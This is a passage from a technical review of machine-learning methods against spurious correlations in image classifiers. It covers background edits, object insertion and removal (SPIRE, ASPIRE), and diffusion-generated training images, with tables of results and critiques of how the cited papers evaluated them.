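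Ryali and colleagues gave some of the views a grey background or one from another image. Because MoCo-v2 also trains the network to distinguish an image from many others, they could add an image of a different object on the same background, which a network that relied on backgrounds would confuse with the original. To separate objects from backgrounds, they used masks from a detector trained without human labels. Afterwards they froze the features and trained a linear classifier on unedited ImageNet photographs.

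The table shows accuracy before and after adding the edits, with the stricter edit for MoCo-v2 and random backgrounds for the other two.

| Test images | MoCo-v2 | BYOL | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.7% → 69.5% | 72.7% → 73.9% | 72.2% → 73.4% |
| ImageNet-v2 (new photographs of the same classes) | 54.7% → 57.2% | 60.7% → 62.1% | 59.3% → 60.7% |
| ObjectNet (photographs with varied backgrounds, viewpoints and orientations) | 14.4% → 18.2% | 20.4% → 22.3% | 16.1% → 18.1% |
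| ImageNet-9, original | 92.7% → 94.2% | 94.9% → 96.0% | 94.1% → 94.9% |
| ImageNet-9, same-class background | 81.8% → 87.9% | 86.2% → 90.1% | 82.2% → 86.3% |
| ImageNet-9, random-class background | 70.7% → 84.1% | 79.6% → 85.5% | 71.3% → 77.0% |

The gains are 5.7 to 13.4 points on ImageNet-9 composites with random-class backgrounds and 1.4 to 2.5 points on ImageNet-v2. Because ImageNet-9 has nine classes and ImageNet-v2 has a thousand, error reduction is a fairer comparison. Errors fell by 20% to 46% on the composites and by 3% to 6% on ImageNet-v2. Even within ImageNet-9, the same networks gained only 0.8 to 1.5 points on the original photographs.

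Part of the difference is expected, because most photographs in a natural test set probably have ordinary backgrounds, which Xiao and colleagues found usually help the classifier. ObjectNet is a better test of unusual settings. The gains there were somewhat larger in percentage points (1.9 to 3.8), but the networks still misclassified more than three quarters of the photographs.

The composites probably also exaggerate the benefit. Ryali and colleagues filled the hole left by a removed object with surrounding scenery, as in ImageNet-9, so their test has the same circularity as Waterbirds. Pasting objects onto same-class backgrounds, which usually suit them, already accounts for 3.9 to 6.1 points of the gain. Some of that may come from practice with pasted objects, and some from better recognition of objects in slightly unfamiliar scenes.

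Background edits barely improved supervised training. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet, and the best version with background edits reached 76.6%, even after more than three times as much training. When half the images had a random background, accuracy fell to 76.0%. Ryali and colleagues suggest that the edits help mainly when training compares images with each other. They found no benefit for a self-supervised method that only predicts how far an image has been rotated.

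Nauen and colleagues, however, found gains in supervised training from scratch on ImageNet and three other image datasets. They also varied the size and position of the pasted objects, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Removing the background lowers accuracy when the label depends on it. Ryali and colleagues trained further networks for longer, with masks from U2-Net, and used their features to classify scenes in Places-205, whose labels name the type of place. The background edits lowered accuracy by 2.9 points for MoCo-v2, 2.4 for BYOL and 1.5 for SwAV.

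### Guiding gradients by the origin of each pixel

Anyone who pastes an image together knows where each pixel came from. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, use this information during training. They compute the gradient of the correct class's score f_y with respect to every pixel, which measures how much a slight change in that pixel would change the score. Then they penalize the gradient outside the object:

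loss = classification loss + α ‖(1 − m) ⊙ ∇f_y(x̃)‖²,

where x̃ is the edited image, m the mask and α the strength of the penalty. A small gradient makes the score insensitive to slight changes in the background, but replacing the whole background could still change the prediction.

For iWildCam, they used ALIA instead of pasting. ALIA edits training photographs with a text-guided image generator. They estimated each mask by marking the pixels that the edit changed least, but only some of these masks outline the animal accurately.

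| Training method | iWildCam | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.0% | 62.2% |
| CutMix | 77.2% | 63.4% |
| ALIA | 83.5% | 71.4% |
| ALIA and gradient penalty | 84.4% | 80.7% |

These are plain accuracies, so the iWildCam column can't be compared with the macro F1 scores above. The 2,224 edited photographs raised iWildCam accuracy by 8.5 points. According to *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024), ALIA also outperformed adding real photographs on iWildCam, but not on Waterbirds.

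The gradient penalty added 9.3 points on Waterbirds but only 0.9 on iWildCam, where results varied by 0.7 points between runs. One plausible reason is that the penalty discourages all use of the background, including the habitat, which carries no useful information in the Waterbirds test set. Inaccurate masks could also be responsible. Nagano and colleagues found that enlarging or shrinking the masks by up to 30% lowered results by less than a point, but they tested this only on Waterbirds and CUB.

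### Why tests on unedited photographs are rarer

Cut edges in the training images should, if anything, make those images less useful for a test on unedited photographs. Gao and colleagues' 6.3-point gain is therefore better evidence of practical value than a larger gain on Waterbirds. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because a new camera can differ in lighting, distance and species mix as well as background.

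Camera traps suit such a study because the camera's number identifies the background without any labelling, the empty frames show the scenery without animals, and held-out cameras provide a realistic test. Most photograph collections have none of these, so someone would have to label the backgrounds by hand, as was done for CounterAnimal, and might still find too few photographs of unusual combinations.

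A composite test needs only masks and a short program. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) introduced one called iWildCam-N, which adds a smaller animal of another species to the background of every iWildCam camera-trap photograph that already contains an animal.

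## Experiments that insert or remove co-occurring objects

A neighbouring object can become a shortcut, just as a background can. In COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, 99% of the photographs with a tennis racket also show a person. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) trained a classifier on COCO that recognized 86.6% of the rackets when a person was in the picture and only 41.2% when nobody was. When they covered up the people in photographs that showed both a person and a racket, the classifier's prediction about the racket changed 63% of the time.

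The model predicted rackets that weren't there only in photographs with people. It did so in just 0.5% of the photographs that showed a person and no racket, but such photographs are so common that they accounted for about 40% of its errors.

### Which edits make racket and person independent

Racket and person divide the photographs into four groups: both, racket only, person only and neither. Plumb and colleagues give an example with 200 photographs, in which 90% of those with a person also show a racket. Their method, SPIRE, adds edited copies to the two rare groups:

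| Group | Original photographs | Edited copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | None | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 40 with the person removed, 40 with a racket inserted | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 40 with the racket removed, 40 with a person inserted | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | None | 90 |

SPIRE removes either the person or the racket from photographs that show both, and adds one or the other to photographs that show neither. It makes each of these four edits on a fraction (2p − 1)/(2p) of the source group, where p is the share of photographs with a person that also show a racket. Here that fraction is 44% of 90 photographs. The edits lower the share that show a racket from 90% to 50% among photographs with a person, and raise it from 10% to 50% among those without one.

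Removing only people would not work nearly as well. With 80 such copies, the racket-only group would also reach 90, but a racket would still appear in 90% of the photographs with a person and 50% of those without. Making rackets independent of people this way would take 800 copies. All the copies would contain a racket, so the classifier could learn that a patched-over region means "racket". In the table, half of the removals and half of the insertions contain a racket, so neither kind of editing flaw predicts the label.

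Removing the person from 80 copies and the racket from another 80 gives the same four totals without any insertions, but it requires almost two copies of each of the 90 source photographs on average.

If two objects rarely appear together, the rare groups are images with both objects and images with neither. A single edit can produce an image with both only by inserting an object, and an image with neither only by removing one. Every image with an insertion then contains the racket and no image with a removal does, so the edits unavoidably create a new cue.

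Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) had earlier removed objects at random in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*. Plumb and colleagues calculated that removing either the racket or the person, where present, from each of the 200 photographs would give 90 images with both, 55 with only a person, 55 with only a racket and 110 with neither. A racket would still appear in 62% of the images with a person and 33% of those without.

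In COCO itself, only about 3% of the photographs show a racket and 54% show a person. Out of 10,000 photographs, about 297 would show both, 3 a racket only, 5,103 a person only and 4,597 neither. For such unequal classes, SPIRE removes the person from δ copies and the racket from another δ. With B, R, P and N for the four group sizes in that order, δ is the smallest positive solution of

B / (B + P + δ) = (R + δ) / (R + N + δ).

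Here δ is about 252. Before the edits, a racket appears in 5.5% of the photographs with a person and 0.07% of those without one. After the edits, it appears in 5.3% of each group. Reweighting could also remove the correlation, but each of the three racket-only photographs would have to count about 89 times.

### What SPIRE finds and what it gains

To find such dependences, Plumb and colleagues tested about 2,700 pairs of objects that appear together in at least 25 training photographs. They covered one object with a grey box and recorded how often the classifier changed its answer about the other. The answer changed at least 40% of the time for 29 pairs, compared with an average of 10% over all pairs, so the grey boxes alone are unlikely to explain those 29. A person can then decide which dependences are spurious.

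Counting co-occurrences would have missed some of these pairs. For example, the classifier relied on the presence of people to recognize toothbrushes, although people are no more common in photographs with toothbrushes than in COCO as a whole. Conversely, when Plumb and colleagues built training sets with very strong correlations, accuracy hardly fell for 5 of 13 pairs.

On the other eight pairs, SPIRE produced the most accurate classifiers when the correlation was strong in either direction. Another experiment repeated Shetty and colleagues' random removals with SPIRE's grey boxes, so that the two methods differed only in the choice of edits. SPIRE had higher accuracy on balanced groups and a smaller gap between recognition with and without the second object, while random removal was somewhat better at reducing false reports.

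For the 29 pairs in the full dataset, they retrained only the classifier's last layer and tested the classifier on unedited photographs. The scores below are *average precision*, the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over classes or pairs. "Balanced" means the second object appears in half of the photographs with the main object and half of those without it.

| Test photographs | Ordinary training | SPIRE |
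|---|---|---|
| COCO, original proportions | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| COCO, balanced | 46.2% | 47.3% |
| UnRel (objects in unusual combinations) | 38.9% | 41.3% |
| SpatialSense (unusual spatial relations) | 20.3% | 20.7% |

The gains are small, and the one on SpatialSense is within the variation between runs. The gap in recognition between photographs with and without the second object shrank by 14% on average, and the corresponding gap in false reports shrank by 28%. For tennis rackets, the recognition gap shrank by 31%, but balanced average precision rose by only 0.6 points, from 79.9% to 80.5%, with a spread of 1.3 points. Part of the recognition gap closed because accuracy fell on photographs with both objects, while it rose on those with only a racket.

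The gain was much larger when the spurious object was almost a substitute for the label. Plumb and colleagues trained a classifier to tell runways from streets, and covering the aeroplanes changed its prediction on 50.7% of the runway photographs. No simple edit turns a runway into a street, so they covered the aeroplanes with grey boxes in every photograph that had them and inserted aeroplanes into the rest. Balanced average precision rose from 48.9% to 83.2%, while the score on the original proportions fell from 95.0% to 92.8%. The grey boxes were now as closely tied to runways as the aeroplanes had been, but this may have done little harm because the test photographs contain no grey boxes.

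SPIRE normally needs object masks, but one variant avoids them by editing the classifier's features instead of the image. It moves the features in the direction that makes a separate, simple classifier detect a person or stop detecting one. This variant scored 81.0% on the balanced racket test, so changing the pixels had no clear advantage for the person and racket pair.

Plumb and colleagues did not test reweighting themselves. They cite earlier findings that it works less well than adding edited images.

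### Removing objects from rooms and streets

Shetty and colleagues removed objects with inpainting instead of grey boxes. They tested classifiers by comparing scores for edited versions of the same photograph. In a picture of a desk, the score for "keyboard" should be lower when the keyboard is missing than when any other object is missing. But in one example, the score was 4.67 without the keyboard and 1.99 without the monitors. An ordinary classifier got the order wrong in 34% of cases overall. For computer mice, it got the order wrong in about 95% of cases, although its average precision on that class was 88%.

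They tried two remedies. One adds copies with a random object removed, and the other also penalizes the classifier for getting the order wrong.

| Training | Wrong order, edited photographs | COCO photographs with a single object | UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34% | 62% | 50% |
| Random removals | 32% | 65% | 54% |
| Removals and order penalty | 25% | 63% | 52% |

The last two columns give average precision. The penalty worked best on edited photographs, but random removal alone did better on both sets of unedited photographs. As with pasted backgrounds, testing on images that resemble the training edits can lead to choosing the wrong method.

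Removing objects from photographs can partly make up for a lack of single-object photographs in the training data. When Shetty and colleagues trained only on photographs with at least two objects, the ordinary classifier's score on single-object photographs fell from 62% to 58%. Training with copies that had objects removed raised it to 60%. On UnRel, these copies raised the score from 46% to 51%, slightly above the 50% that ordinary training reached with all the photographs.

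They found a more worrying dependence in *segmentation*, where a network labels every pixel. Removing a car noticeably changed how well the network outlined the road in 21% of cases and the sidewalk in 22%. Training on images with objects removed reduced these figures to 9% and 14%, and also improved segmentation of unedited photographs without cars. The scores below are *intersection over union*, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover together.

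| Unedited photographs | Road, ordinary | Road, with removals | Sidewalk, ordinary | Sidewalk, with removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With cars (258) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Without cars (149) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The choice of objects mattered here too. Removing objects at random lowered the average score over all classes from 0.377 to 0.320, probably because the inpainting network could not convincingly fill the space left by a bed or a sofa. Favouring small objects avoided this drop, with a score of 0.379.

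### A remedy without edited images

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, tried to make better use of the few existing photographs that show objects without the things they usually appear with. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, repeated the experiments and gave a corrected count for COCO of 2,180 training photographs of skis with a person and 29 without one.

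The method, *feature splitting*, divides the features that enter the network's last layer into two halves. For a photograph of skis alone, it replaces the second half with a recent average, so the network has to learn from the first half. The network uses both halves for all other photographs and at test time. Singh and colleagues also give the rare photographs more weight, by the square root of the ratio of common to rare photographs, which for skis is √(2,180/29), or about 8.7.

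The table shows average precision for the 20 classes that depended most on a neighbour.

| Training | Without neighbour, original | Without neighbour, repeated | With neighbour, original | With neighbour, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5% | 23.9% | 66.2% | 65.0% |
| Tenfold weight on the rare photographs | 30.4% | 28.5% | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Feature splitting | 28.8% | 28.1% | 66.0% | 64.8% |

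Plain reweighting helped the rare cases at least as much as feature splitting did, but it lowered performance on the common ones by about 5 points, while feature splitting barely lowered it. Feature splitting still depends on reweighting, because Kim and colleagues got only 23.6% on the rare cases with splitting alone. They got 24.0% with the extra weight alone.

The ranking of the methods changes with the dataset. On clothing attributes, such as a "trapeze" cut that usually comes with stripes, Kim and colleagues recognized 29.5% of the rare cases with tenfold weighting and 12.2% with feature splitting. On animal attributes, feature splitting did not help. Some of the test groups are also tiny, such as the nine photographs of skis alone.

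Plumb and colleagues compared feature splitting with SPIRE on all of COCO. Feature splitting lowered balanced average precision from 46.2% to 44.7%, while SPIRE raised it to 47.3%. They used the default setting for feature splitting because the one they had tuned did poorly. They suggest that dividing the features into two halves may be too crude when a network has to unlearn many dependencies at once.

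### ASPIRE

SPIRE and feature splitting need labels for the neighbouring objects. ASPIRE, by Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *ASPIRE*, uses language models to propose them. It has six steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and sample some of the training images that it classifies correctly, since most of these should contain the spurious feature.
2. Have a captioning model describe each image, for example as a man and his dogs riding a sled in the snow.
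3. Have GPT-4 list the objects and the background in the caption, leaving out the class itself ("dog sled"), and suggest a contrasting background, such as a desert.
4. Remove one listed object at a time, using pretrained models that locate it, outline it and fill the hole. Separately, have an image editor replace the background. If the classifier then gives a wrong answer, count the missing object or background as a suspect.
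5. For each class, take the three most frequent suspects and use the edited images without them to personalize Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The personalization changes only how the model represents one word, the class name.
6. Generate new images, add them to the training set and retrain the classifier.

The fifth step is necessary because Stable Diffusion has learned the same correlations. It often generates dogs even when prompted for a dog sled without a dog.

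ASPIRE ranks suspected spurious features by the number of wrong predictions their removal causes, whereas SPIRE uses the share of predictions that change. A very common object can therefore appear on ASPIRE's list even if removing it rarely causes an error.

Ghosh and colleagues combined ASPIRE with nine training methods and report higher worst-group accuracy for all of them:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCo Dogs | Hard ImageNet |
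|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 43.4% | 42.3% | 12.6% |
| Ordinary, with untargeted generated images | 75.7% | 45.7% | 46.8% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary, with ASPIRE | 78.7% | 50.5% | 51.6% | 50.1% |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 75.4% | 65.6% |
| GroupDRO, with ASPIRE | 92.8% | 90.1% | 78.7% | 67.4% |

The second row, a control, shows that extra synthetic images alone explain only part of the gain. But GroupDRO without new images beats ordinary training with ASPIRE on all four datasets, by 13 to 38 points. ASPIRE adds only 1 to 3 points to GroupDRO. ASPIRE's main advantage is that it needs no group labels.

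Only Hard ImageNet is mainly about co-occurring objects. Its 15 classes include volleyballs, seat belts and swimming caps, which usually appear with people. Ghosh and colleagues made a new test set for it with 25 images per class that contain the spurious features and 25 that don't.

The scores on this test set are hard to interpret. Ordinary training with ASPIRE has an average accuracy of 96.5%, but the average could be at most 75% if the worst group, with 50.1% accuracy, made up half of the test images. Either the worst group is much smaller, perhaps the 25 images of one class, or the average uses different weights. GroupDRO's 65.6% is also surprising, because the method needs group labels and failed on Waterbirds when the minority groups were empty. Ghosh and colleagues describe this training set as having no group labels and no images without the spurious features.

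It is also unclear how much object removal contributes. Averaged over the datasets, worst-group accuracy was 71.8% with all the steps, 70.7% without object removal and 66.4% without background replacement. Background replacement is more important according to these figures, but Ghosh and colleagues conclude the opposite in their text.

### Shadows, leftovers and objects in the wrong place

Removing an object from an image can leave its shadow behind, and removing a player can leave a racket hanging in mid-air. *CrimEdit* (2025) reports that plain inpainting models also often fill the hole with an unwanted new object. Some newer models learn from pairs of images with and without an object, so they can also remove its visual effects, such as shadows, if the mask covers them.

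Researchers can avoid some of these flaws by choosing objects that are easier to remove. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that only removes objects covering 1.5% to 20% of the image and hardly overlapping with others. The pipeline also enlarges each mask slightly to catch leftover pixels. For *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), annotators rated 100 edited frames on whether the object was gone, whether its visual effects were gone and whether the rest of the frame was unchanged.

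Realism matters most when the edited images serve as a test. *What Do They See?* (2026) removes objects from street scenes one by one, using photorealistic inpainting so that a changed output reflects the missing object and not an odd-looking patch. For training, Plumb and colleagues found no benefit from realism. On bottles and people, the object pair they used to choose settings, balanced accuracy was 70.4% with grey boxes and 70.2% with inpainting. Their method, SPIRE, can use crude patches because it is designed to spread them evenly over both labels.

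Inserted objects can also look wrong because they don't suit their surroundings. Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018), in *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, trained a network to predict from the surroundings alone which kind of object belongs in a blanked-out box. For each image, they tried 200 random boxes and pasted up to two objects into boxes where the network scored that kind of object above 0.8. They then trained object detectors, which find objects and draw boxes around them, and tested them on ordinary photographs. The table gives average precision over five classes (aeroplane, bicycle, bird, boat and bottle), recalculated from the individual scores because two of the published averages don't match them.

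| Training images | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 50.7% |
| With objects also pasted in random places | 50.7% |
| With objects also pasted in suitable places | 57.5% |
| Objects of the class only in random places | 33.8% |
| Each object enlarged and pasted back in its own place | 51.6% |

The images in the last row have visible seams around every object but the right surroundings, and they give slightly better results than the original photographs. The large loss in the row above therefore comes from the wrong surroundings, not the seams. A single detector trained on all 20 classes, and so on far more examples, gained only 1.3 points from pasting objects in suitable places.

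### Co-occurrences worth keeping

Dvornik and colleagues' method would paste a racket where rackets usually appear, probably near a person, and so strengthen the correlation that SPIRE removes. This helps when the test photographs contain the usual combinations of objects, because nearby objects then help to identify one that is small or blurred. Plumb and colleagues accept that removing a model's dependence on co-occurring objects may not be worthwhile if the same combinations will appear when the model is used.

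Some dependences on co-occurring objects are reasonable. Shetty and colleagues found that removing a plant affected the network's outline of its pot in 50% of cases, often because the network relabelled the pot as a trash can. They regard this dependence as harmless because an empty pot looks more like a trash can. Using cars to tell the road from the sidewalk is different, since a self-driving car has to recognize an empty road.

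### Objects that vision-language models only imagine

Models that answer questions about images can also report an object because objects that often appear with it are in the image. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) introduced a test for this, POPEv2, with 500 COCO photographs and 500 copies in which a black patch covers one object. The model must answer whether the object is present in each image, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. The photographs come from COCO's training set, which many such models were trained on, so a false "yes" could also come from having memorised the original photograph. The patch can also cause errors, as deleting parts of the image did in the SpurLens experiments.

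Several groups have used object removal to correct models. *HII-DPO* (2026) looks for images in which a model still reports a removed object because the scene suggests it, and uses them for preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The removal pipeline with the size limits supplies images for *unlearning*, further training that aims to erase a learned association. CIPHER, described in *CFCamo* (2026), needs no retraining. It uses edited images to find directions in the model's internal features that are associated with false reports, and removes those directions while the model is answering.

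## Generated images against reweighting and balanced real data

Training on edited images usually raises worst-group accuracy, but so does reweighting, which needs no generator. A fair comparison gives both approaches the same network and pretraining, the same group labels for training and for choosing settings, and the same number of real minority images. It also counts the labelling and computing each requires. Published comparisons seldom meet all these conditions.

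### One method, three scores

Three papers from 2026 report GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 82.2%, 89.9% and 91.6%, all with a ResNet-50. Roder and Schweighofer got 82.2% by running the method themselves. They decided when to stop training based on overall validation accuracy, which ignores the groups, and this may explain much of why their figure is lower. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, copied 89.9% from earlier publications. Yadav and colleagues list 91.6% without saying whether they ran GroupDRO or copied the figure. The 91.6% result has a spread of 1.3 points over three runs, so the two higher scores may differ only by chance.

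Scores for ordinary training vary between papers too. Roder and Schweighofer report 74.9% on Waterbirds, whereas Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, report 63.7%. The same final accuracy would count as a gain about 11 points larger in the second paper.

It is easy to overlook that methods can learn from different numbers of real minority images. Waterbirds has 56 waterbirds on land in its training set and another 133 in its validation set. DFR retrains the last layer on the validation images, so it learns from all 189, while a method that uses the validation set only to choose settings learns from 56.

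Labeling images often takes little time. At five seconds per picture, one person could sort the backgrounds of all 1,199 Waterbirds validation images into land and water in about 100 minutes. Generating images requires more computing. Yadav and colleagues make four large images from each training image, or about 19,000 for Waterbirds. For CelebA, Luo and colleagues generate 162,770 new training images, as many as the original training set contains.

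### Subsampling and plain reweighting

Idrissi and colleagues found that subsampling and plain reweighting matched the best methods of the time, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) explains mathematically why discarding images can help. It analyses a linear classifier with the widest possible margin between two classes, on data with heavy-tailed noise, where extreme values are fairly common. Such a classifier depends on the most extreme examples, and a large group contains more of them than a small one. The classifier therefore tends to rely on the spurious feature when the groups are unbalanced, and cutting them all to the same size lowers the worst-group error.

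In Bell and colleagues' runs, plain reweighting beat GroupDRO on Waterbirds, which also supports the simple methods. But the papers on the four generative methods below leave both subsampling and plain reweighting out of their main comparisons.

### DDB: keeping the background and repainting the animal

Most of the edits described so far replace the background. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *DDB*, make label-changing counterfactuals instead, such as turning a landbird in a forest into a waterbird in the same forest. The method has five steps:

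1. Teach Stable Diffusion a new word for each class by adjusting the word's numerical representation on 20 to 40 images of that class.
2. Select the training images that an ordinary network classifies with the lowest loss, as a way of finding the majority groups. On Waterbirds, 97% of the selected images belong to those groups, but on CelebA only 63% do.
3. Outline the animal with a segmentation model that follows a text prompt.
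4. Add noise inside the outline only, then remove it under the guidance of the other class's word.
5. Discard failed edits and retrain the network on the originals and the remaining edits.

In the fourth step, the image after t rounds of noise is

z_t = (1 − M) ⊙ z₀ + M ⊙ (√ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε),

where z₀ is a compressed version of the original, M the mask, ε random noise and ᾱ_t a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. Outside the mask, the original stays as it was.

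Yazdan Parast and colleagues use the ordinary network to filter out failed edits. They keep an edit if the network gives the old class a lower probability on the edited image than it does on average across that class's training images, and if the repainted region contributes enough to the new class's score. They measure this contribution by adding up the score's gradients along a straight path from the original image to the edited one.

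| Dataset | Images repainted | Discarded | Worst-group accuracy, all edits kept | Worst-group accuracy, failed edits discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2,412 | 924 | 91.3% | 93.0% |
| CelebA | 14,000 | 8,308 | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| MetaShift | 800 | 433 | 80.6% | 81.2% |

(The CelebA total uses the paper's count of images by group, because a figure of 120,000 elsewhere in the paper appears to be a misprint.)

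Discarding helps most on CelebA, where the masks are often faulty for people who are bald or wearing hats. On MetaShift, three quarters of the attempts to turn dogs into cats failed, often because the dog was tiny or not in the picture.

Testing edits with a biased network works only if the network also uses the bird, as the ordinary network does on Waterbirds. If the network used only the background, the repainted region would contribute nothing to its output when a waterbird replaced the landbird, and every edit would fail the test.

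DDB's 93.0% on Waterbirds may be optimistic. It comes from learning the new words on 30 images, while 10, 20 and 40 images gave 90.5%, 89.9% and 90.3%. The reported spread of 0.1 points reflects repeated retraining but not repeated image generation. Yadav and colleagues, who compare their method with DDB, report 88.4% for it, with a spread of 1.8 points.

DDB needs no group labels for the training set, but Yazdan Parast and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels there. They could also take the images for the new words from that set. DDB therefore needs about as much labelling as DFR.

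### SAGE: generating more images of rare clusters

SAGE, the method of Luo and colleagues, does without group labels. It relies on the tendency of images with the same spurious feature to lie close together in CLIP's feature space:

1. Sort the images of each class into clusters by their CLIP features.
2. Give each cluster its own new word and fine-tune Stable Diffusion to produce that cluster's images from the class name and the word.
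3. Merge clusters within a class whose words have ended up with very similar representations.
4. Generate as many images as the training set contains, favouring rare clusters, and train an ordinary network on the old and new images together.
5. Generate a second set with equally many images for every merged cluster, and retrain the last layer on it, as in DFR.

In the fourth step, each merged cluster gets a share of the new images proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of images it already has. If there were only two clusters, with 500 and 25 images, and 525 new images to divide, the common cluster would get 25 and the rare one 500, so both would then have 525.

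Luo and colleagues checked afterwards whether the clusters correspond to the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, 93.7% of the images share the most common background type in their cluster, which is only a modest improvement on the 86.0% that a single cluster for each class would score. On CelebA, 98.2% share the most common sex in their cluster, compared with 58.0% for a single cluster for each class.

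The paper tests the parts separately, which shows where the gain comes from. These are worst-group accuracies:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| With untargeted Stable Diffusion images | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| With images of rare clusters | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Original images, last layer retrained on a generated balanced set | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
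| Original images, last layer retrained on a real balanced set | 89.7% | 62.8% | 69.5% |
| Full method | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Adding images of rare clusters to the training set gains only 4 to 6 points. On Waterbirds and CelebA, nearly all of the improvement comes from retraining the last layer, so the generated images mainly replace the balanced set of real photographs that DFR uses.

On Waterbirds, real photographs still do slightly better in that role. The 20-point advantage of generated images on CelebA is misleading, because Luo and colleagues ran a simplified DFR that fits the last layer once, without the full version's repeated sampling and penalty. The full version has reached 88.3% on CelebA.

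Choosing settings is also a problem again with the generated balanced set. The table shows the best of three sizes, and on Waterbirds the other two gave 84.1% and 85.9%. The threshold for merging clusters also differs between datasets. Luo and colleagues don't explain how to choose the size or the threshold without group labels.

### Matched pairs before GroupDRO

Yadav and colleagues use their four versions of each image as matched pairs. Before any training on labels, their network learns to give two versions of the same bird similar features. With z and z′ for the features of the two versions and sim for the similarity of their directions, the loss is

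−log [ exp(sim(z, z′)/τ) / Σₙ exp(sim(z, zₙ)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over all the other images in the batch, including the partner, and τ is 0.2. At this value, raising the similarity of a pair from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies its term by about 7. If the two versions show a lake and a forest, the network can only match them by the bird. Yadav and colleagues then train on the labels, at first with equal group weights and later with GroupDRO, using lower learning rates for the early layers to protect what they have learned.

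| Version of the method | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| Full method | 92.5% |
| Without the matched pairs | 89.6% |
| Without the initial phase of equal group weights | 87.7% |
| Without separate learning rates | 85.8% |

The second row is GroupDRO trained directly on the generated images. It reaches 89.6%, below the 91.6% that Yadav and colleagues list for GroupDRO on real images. The matched pairs add 2.9 points, which supports using edited images as pairs rather than only as extra data.

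However, the separate learning rates matter more than the pairs, and the GroupDRO baseline may not have used separate rates. The paper doesn't include a fairer baseline with the same learning rates and initial phase that learns its features from ordinary pairs, such as two crops of one photograph.

The paper's group counts for Waterbirds don't match its prompts. Two of the four prompts describe water and two describe land, so the number of waterbirds on land should rise from 56 to about 2,200. The paper lists 280, exactly five times the original number, as if every edited image had kept its old background type. According to the text, the prompt determines the group, so the list is probably organised by source image. If GroupDRO had used the listed groups, many of its background labels would have been wrong.

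### A generator for each cluster, and a stronger bias

Basu and colleagues assume that all training images have group labels. Their method, Clustered DreamBooth, builds on DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a text-to-image model on a handful of pictures of a particular subject. Because a group such as blond men is far more varied than a single subject, they split each group into clusters and fine-tune one generator per cluster, for a total of 12 on Waterbirds and 80 on CelebA.

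They generate 5,000 images for each group and keep the 75% that best match the class name and the group's real images according to CLIP. They first train a network on these images, then retrain its last layer on all the real images.

They also repeated the experiments with 99.9% of the training images in the majority groups. On Waterbirds, that leaves about five minority images, too few to train a generator. They therefore train the generators on the majority groups and change the prompt to generate the rare combination, which still requires someone to know which combination is missing.

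The table shows worst-group accuracy under the original bias and the stronger bias. UTKFace is a dataset of face images in which the label is sex and the spurious feature is age. SELF, like DFR, retrains the last layer.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% → 29.0% | 47.8% → 31.7% | 74.3% → 31.0% |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% → 23.5% | 88.9% → 27.2% | 81.6% → 30.5% |
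| SELF | 93.0% → 25.5% | 83.9% → 45.6% | 65.9% → 0.6% |
| Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning | 74.6% → 69.9% | 76.4% → 77.1% | 62.0% → 67.8% |
| DreamBooth, one generator per group | 89.3% → 82.4% | 82.1% → 78.8% | 57.9% → 66.9% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1% → 84.2% | 84.1% → 81.8% | 76.0% → 60.5% |

GroupDRO beats every generator on all three datasets with the original bias, but every generator beats GroupDRO by at least 30 points when the bias is stronger. The latter result agrees with Roder and Schweighofer's test without minority images, and shows that reweighting can do worse than generation even when a few such images remain. On Waterbirds, the ranking changes somewhere between 240 minority images and about five. Basu and colleagues tested no values in between, so the point at which a generator starts to beat GroupDRO is unknown.

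Part of the advantage comes from outside data. Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast number of photographs, probably including many of blond men. A user could also search for such photographs and add them directly to the training data, but none of these papers tests that.

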